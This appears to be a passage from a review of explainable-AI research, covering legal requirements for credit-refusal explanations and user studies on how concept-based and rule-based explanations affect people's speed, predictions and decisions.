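A lender that cites only features applicants can change could avoid bad advice, but it would hide other things they have a right to care about. An applicant refused mainly because of an old bankruptcy can't undo it, but she may want to dispute the record or object to the rule. Barocas and colleagues distinguish explanations that help a person get a different result from explanations that justify the result she got. No single list of features serves both purposes well. To pick the most useful advice, the lender would also have to ask the applicant for more private information, such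 as whether she can work longer hours or wait. The lender may also choose the advice that suits its own interests.

US credit law has long required the second kind of explanation. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, a lender that refused credit had to give its actual reasons, including every principal one, though in practice no more than four. Acceptable reasons included "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender did not have to say how or why a factor had counted against the applicant, or how large a change would have reversed the decision.

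Official guidance suggested finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who had only just qualified. If those people averaged 40 points for income and 20 for time in the job, the applicant in the example, with 45 and 10, would receive "length of employment" as the reason. This is better advice for her than "earn $5,000 more" because it gives her a reason not to change jobs. However, it doesn't tell her that six months would be enough.

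Lawyers disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, created a right to an explanation. An official working party concluded that the law required at least explanations of specific decisions. Broniatowski quotes a recital to the law that mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". These accounts date from 2019 and 2021, so they do not establish what a lender must disclose in late 2026.

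### Groups that users define

Instead of guessing what each audience needs, a developer can let users choose the variables. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, describe a network whose users sort the features into groups before training. Each group has its own small network, and a gating network decides which groups to use for a particular case:

output = G₁(x) × f₁(x₁) + G₂(x) × f₂(x₂) + … + G_K(x) × f_K(x_K).

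Here x₁ contains only the features in group 1, f₁ is that group's network, and G₁(x) is its weight. If the weight is zero, the group's network does not affect the output. The aim is to be able to tell a user that the model reached its output because of a few categories she understands and nothing else.

The researchers tested this on 45 measures of students' activity in online courses, which they used to predict who would succeed. They grouped the measures by the research papers they came from, by aspects of learning such as effort and regularity, and by categories that GPT-4 suggested. In three of four courses, the grouped model was more accurate than an ordinary network, but this comparison includes only the best-performing versions of the grouped model, so a teacher's first choice might do worse. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) acknowledges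 that performance may suffer if a user-defined group of measures carries little information about the outcome.

The words "only because" are too strong, because the gating network receives all the features. A student's forum posts can therefore change how much weight "effort" gets even when the model doesn't use the group that contains them. The explanation also identifies only groups of features, so, as with the "labour market" nodes of a Concept Tree, a teacher who learns that "regularity" mattered doesn't know which habit to encourage. In a user study, participants preferred these explanations to those of other interpretable models and rated them as more useful and easier to act on. *A Human-Centric Approach* calls the results on users' perceptions preliminary, because the presentation of the explanations influenced them.

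### Several views of the same evidence

Another approach is to give each audience its own explanation and link them all to the same records. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes this for when engineers, managers and the public need to understand the same work at different depths. Each explanation states what it simplifies and directs readers to the supporting material or to someone who can explain it. When a claim or evidence changes, someone reviews every explanation that depends on it.

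Without that last step, the versions can come to disagree. Zhu and colleagues imagine scientists and plant operators who rely on the same findings about a battery material. If new data leads the scientists to revise their account, operators may keep following outdated guidance unless somebody is responsible for telling them. Reviews take time, and privacy rules may keep some readers from seeing the evidence. People can also become less willing to question a shared account once it becomes the official one, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that critics may need an independent account. They examined the proposal only in hypothetical cases and did not test it with users.

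Two versions of an explanation can conflict even when both are correct, up to date and based on the same evidence. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the effect of race in a model that predicts reoffending by including it in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". Suppose this concept combines race, which adds 6 points to a defendant's risk score, with income, which subtracts 4, and education, which subtracts 2. An ethicist who sees the separate features will learn that race raised the score. A judge who sees only the combined concept will read that socioeconomic factors contributed 0 points, and may conclude that they made no difference. To avoid misleading her, the judge's version would have to include the fact that race is part of the concept and that large contributions within it cancelled out.

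## How many concepts a reader can use, and how exact they should be

If the judge's explanation has to mention race and the contributions that cancelled out, it gets longer, and at some point she will skip parts of it or make mistakes. Experiments on this have measured four outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how fast they can use it, whether they can predict the model's output from it, and whether they make better decisions. These don't always go together. Someone may like an explanation that slows her down, or predict a model's output well and still follow that output when it is wrong.

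### Why a new name can cost time

In psychology, a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy for someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses "cognitive chunk" for a combination of conditions that may recur in an explanation, with or without a name. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of an alien that counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing.

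Such a name can shorten a text. If two rules apply to aliens that are "checking the news or coughing", writing out the phrase both times takes ten words, while defining it once and using "windy" twice takes eight. But a reader who knows that the alien is coughing must find the definition, conclude that the alien is windy, and look for the rules about windy aliens. If the phrase is written out, she can find the rules by searching for "coughing". Narayanan and colleagues still expected names to save time, because readers would have fewer long clauses to read.

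To test this, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. The table gives the estimated effect on response time, counting only correct answers.

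| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |
| One more chunk | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | +7.9 s | +13.0 s |

Adding and naming chunks had statistically clear effects for both food and medicine. Length had clear effects for only one of them, and repetition had no clear effect for either. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. These results suggest that developers of rule-based explanations, who often try to avoid repetition, should worry more about new concepts.

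Each question concerned a different alien, so the participants had no chance to get used to a name. The experiment is therefore a better argument against coining terms for a patient than against using a specialist's own vocabulary or Hewitt and colleagues' new words, which people would use many times.

Participants also made more mistakes when asked what a change would do than when asked to predict a recommendation. In the experiments on length, questions about changes took them 14 to 21 seconds longer. On Woodward's account, the purpose of an explanation is to answer such questions, so a reader who can follow an explanation may still struggle to use it.

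### Long lists of familiar concepts

Familiar concepts need no definition, but the reader still has to check each one. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed 125 crowdworkers photographs of places, such as bedrooms and shops. Most participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. For each of four kinds of scene, a program then added up the weights of the marked concepts, and the highest total counted as the participant's prediction of the model's output. Another group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

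| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give 100% accuracy, so the wrong predictions came from mistakes in recognising the concepts. Guessing would give 25%. With longer lists, people spent less time on each concept (1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, 2.2 with 8) and missed more of them. Those with 32 concepts saw only five photographs each, because the full set of ten had proved too long and overwhelming.

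Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each size gave the model's actual output. About 73% chose 16 or fewer, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. This is a reasonable summary of participants' preferences, but the results don't show that people couldn't cope with more. Recognition declined gradually, predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody had to use a list of 64. The 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird models are too many by any of these measures, unless a program selects a few for each photograph. For example, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve an output.

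People sometimes prefer longer explanations. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, asked 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts to rate their satisfaction with explanations of a reasoning program's conclusions about ships and weather. Participants wanted low-level logical steps left out, but otherwise tended to prefer fuller explanations in which the causes fitted together. They gave lower ratings to explanations padded with common knowledge, and the experts did not need the background information. The number of concepts is therefore only a rough guide to how long an explanation will seem.

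### Which concepts end up on the list

A short list of concepts can still be misleading if it depends on the photographs used to make it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, each time using a different collection of photographs with labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with the first collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the second. For a cornfield, "dog" was important only with the second collection.

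Dogs appear in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other, and bedroom pictures in one collection tend to show a person or animal on a bed rather than the whole room. Concept activation vectors for the same 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1 between the two collections, even though each set of vectors detected its concepts fairly well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to those the model learned from, but this advice is hard to follow because few such collections have concept labels.

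They also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they explain. They measured this with normalized average precision, which is high when a detector ranks images containing a thing above images without it, and is adjusted for how common the thing is. The median was 37.5% for scenes and 7.6% for concepts. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". A network probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first detecting bathtubs if it can barely detect bathtubs.

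This comparison favours the scenes, because the researchers used a network trained to recognise them but only simple linear classifiers for the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained whole networks on bird attributes and got much better results, though on a different measure. A low score is a good reason to doubt that this network relies on the concept, but not to conclude that the concept cannot be learned.

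### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) distinguished understanding a model from using it well. In four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. The researchers picked apartments for which the two versions gave nearly identical predictions, so differences in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

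People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, this was true even though they said they were more confident in the model.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by an implausible $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although seeing it might have helped them spot the mistake.

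In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among people who got a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distract people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so even a very short explanation can have this effect. Asking a doctor for her own diagnosis first, or warning her that a case is unusual, may therefore help more than removing a few concepts.

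In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. The combination of many features and visible weights seems to be the cause, since showing eight features without weights did not have this effect.

### Concept images that match too closely

Some explanations present a concept as a set of images instead of a word. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people from a university's participant pool rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation showed five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar to the original scene. These images either matched the original in a given respect or varied in that respect. The table gives the average ratings of the AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

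| Property of the scene | Same in all images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action, such as walking | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three matter for judging danger, so it makes sense to prefer an AI that keeps them constant. The background did not matter here, and five images with the same background suggest that the AI has partly learned to recognize the place and may fail elsewhere. Participants should therefore have preferred varied backgrounds, but only 5 of the 59 clearly did. Another 14 preferred the same background and 40 showed little preference, although an instruction video had warned them about images that are too similar.

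Participants even preferred a constant background when the images varied in distance and direction but showed the same action. They were rewarding an AI that seemed to ignore where the person was and rely on the scenery. In an earlier study by Müller, people also gave low ratings when the images showed various activities on the tracks instead of the exact one in the original scene. But if an AI responds the same way to anyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, proportionality favours the general concept "on the tracks". People seem to treat a close match as a sign of quality, whether or not the details affect the AI's response.

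Participants may have noticed the repeated background even though their ratings did not reflect it. Müller and Klausing suggest that they may have considered which properties matter for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. Participants also never had to predict the AI's next output. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, people did learn to predict the outputs of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, but they saw small crops that isolated what it relied on, which made the pattern easier to find than it would be across five whole scenes.

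### Whether concepts improve decisions

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 705 lay participants, that tested whether concepts people understand also help them make decisions. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. The model in each experiment used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and was right about eight of the ten items each person saw.

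| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the answer raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. For sparrows, people did significantly better than without help only when they saw concepts, but this is weaker evidence for concepts than a clear advantage over the answer alone would be.

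The most encouraging result is that seeing fixed concepts seemed to reduce over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the sparrow experiment did not clearly replicate it.

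About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises this group's accuracy for sparrows to 86%, slightly but significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but the remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never changed concepts made no difference for emails, though motivation may matter more when the answer depends on looking closely at a bird. They expect concepts to help most when people are unsure of the answer and can easily see whether each concept is present.

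*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a bottleneck model with 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten skin lesions. The model diagnosed about 70% of these lesions correctly, and the clinicians about 78%. The clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time when they left its concepts unchanged, but agreed with its original answer only 66% of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust a model to the right degree. But clinicians may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model. All of them saw concepts, so the experiment cannot show whether concepts improved their diagnoses.

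The clinicians' changes generally left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate overall. Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections did reduce errors, but that result may not hold for real clinicians. A clinician may correct only two or three concepts, and these may not be the ones the model weights heavily.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Concepts raised the share of moves that matched a strategy guide from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Being able to change the concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not clearly improve their play.

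Other evidence from clinicians is thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts. In a separate study, ten radiologists detected lesions no better with explanations that marked influential areas of the image. The groups were small, and the studies had different designs. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes a study in which saliency maps, which also mark influential areas, made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than a model's output alone did.

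Explanations of any kind can also make clinicians too trusting. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links this to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

### From crowdworkers to experts

The table lists who took part in each study and what the researchers measured. "Opinions" covers preference, satisfaction, confidence and trust.

| Study | Participants | Opinions | Speed | Predicting the model | Decisions |
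|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | 367 crowdworkers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 crowdworkers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Blom and colleagues | 123 crowdworkers, 5 experts | yes | no | no | no |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 crowdworkers | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Müller and Klausing | 59 novices | yes | no | no | no |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 lay people | yes | no | no | yes |
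| Furby and colleagues | 12 clinicians, 104 lay people | yes | no | no | yes |

The results about speed and list length probably apply to experts too, but with effects of a different size. A specialist also takes longer to check 32 concepts than 8, but she recognises each one faster and knows which to skip. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that recognising concepts does not depend on knowledge of machine learning. This is plausible for beds and sofas, but recognising a pigment network depends on knowledge of skin. Ramaswamy and colleagues also think a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list if it made the explanation more accurate.

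It is less clear whether experts would catch the mistakes that lay people missed, though an estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms whether or not a column of weights was shown beside it. Experts may also disagree with novices about which details are irrelevant. The railway study treated the background as unimportant, but train drivers use a person's surroundings to judge danger.

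Expertise could make concepts more or less useful for decisions. If Bogani and colleagues are right that concepts help people who are unsure, a confident dermatologist has less to gain than a novice. But she is also better able to notice when the model has wrongly detected clustered brown dots. Chanda's group ran a trial with 76 dermatologists in which explanations in dermatological terms raised accuracy about as much as concepts did for lay people judging emails and sparrows.
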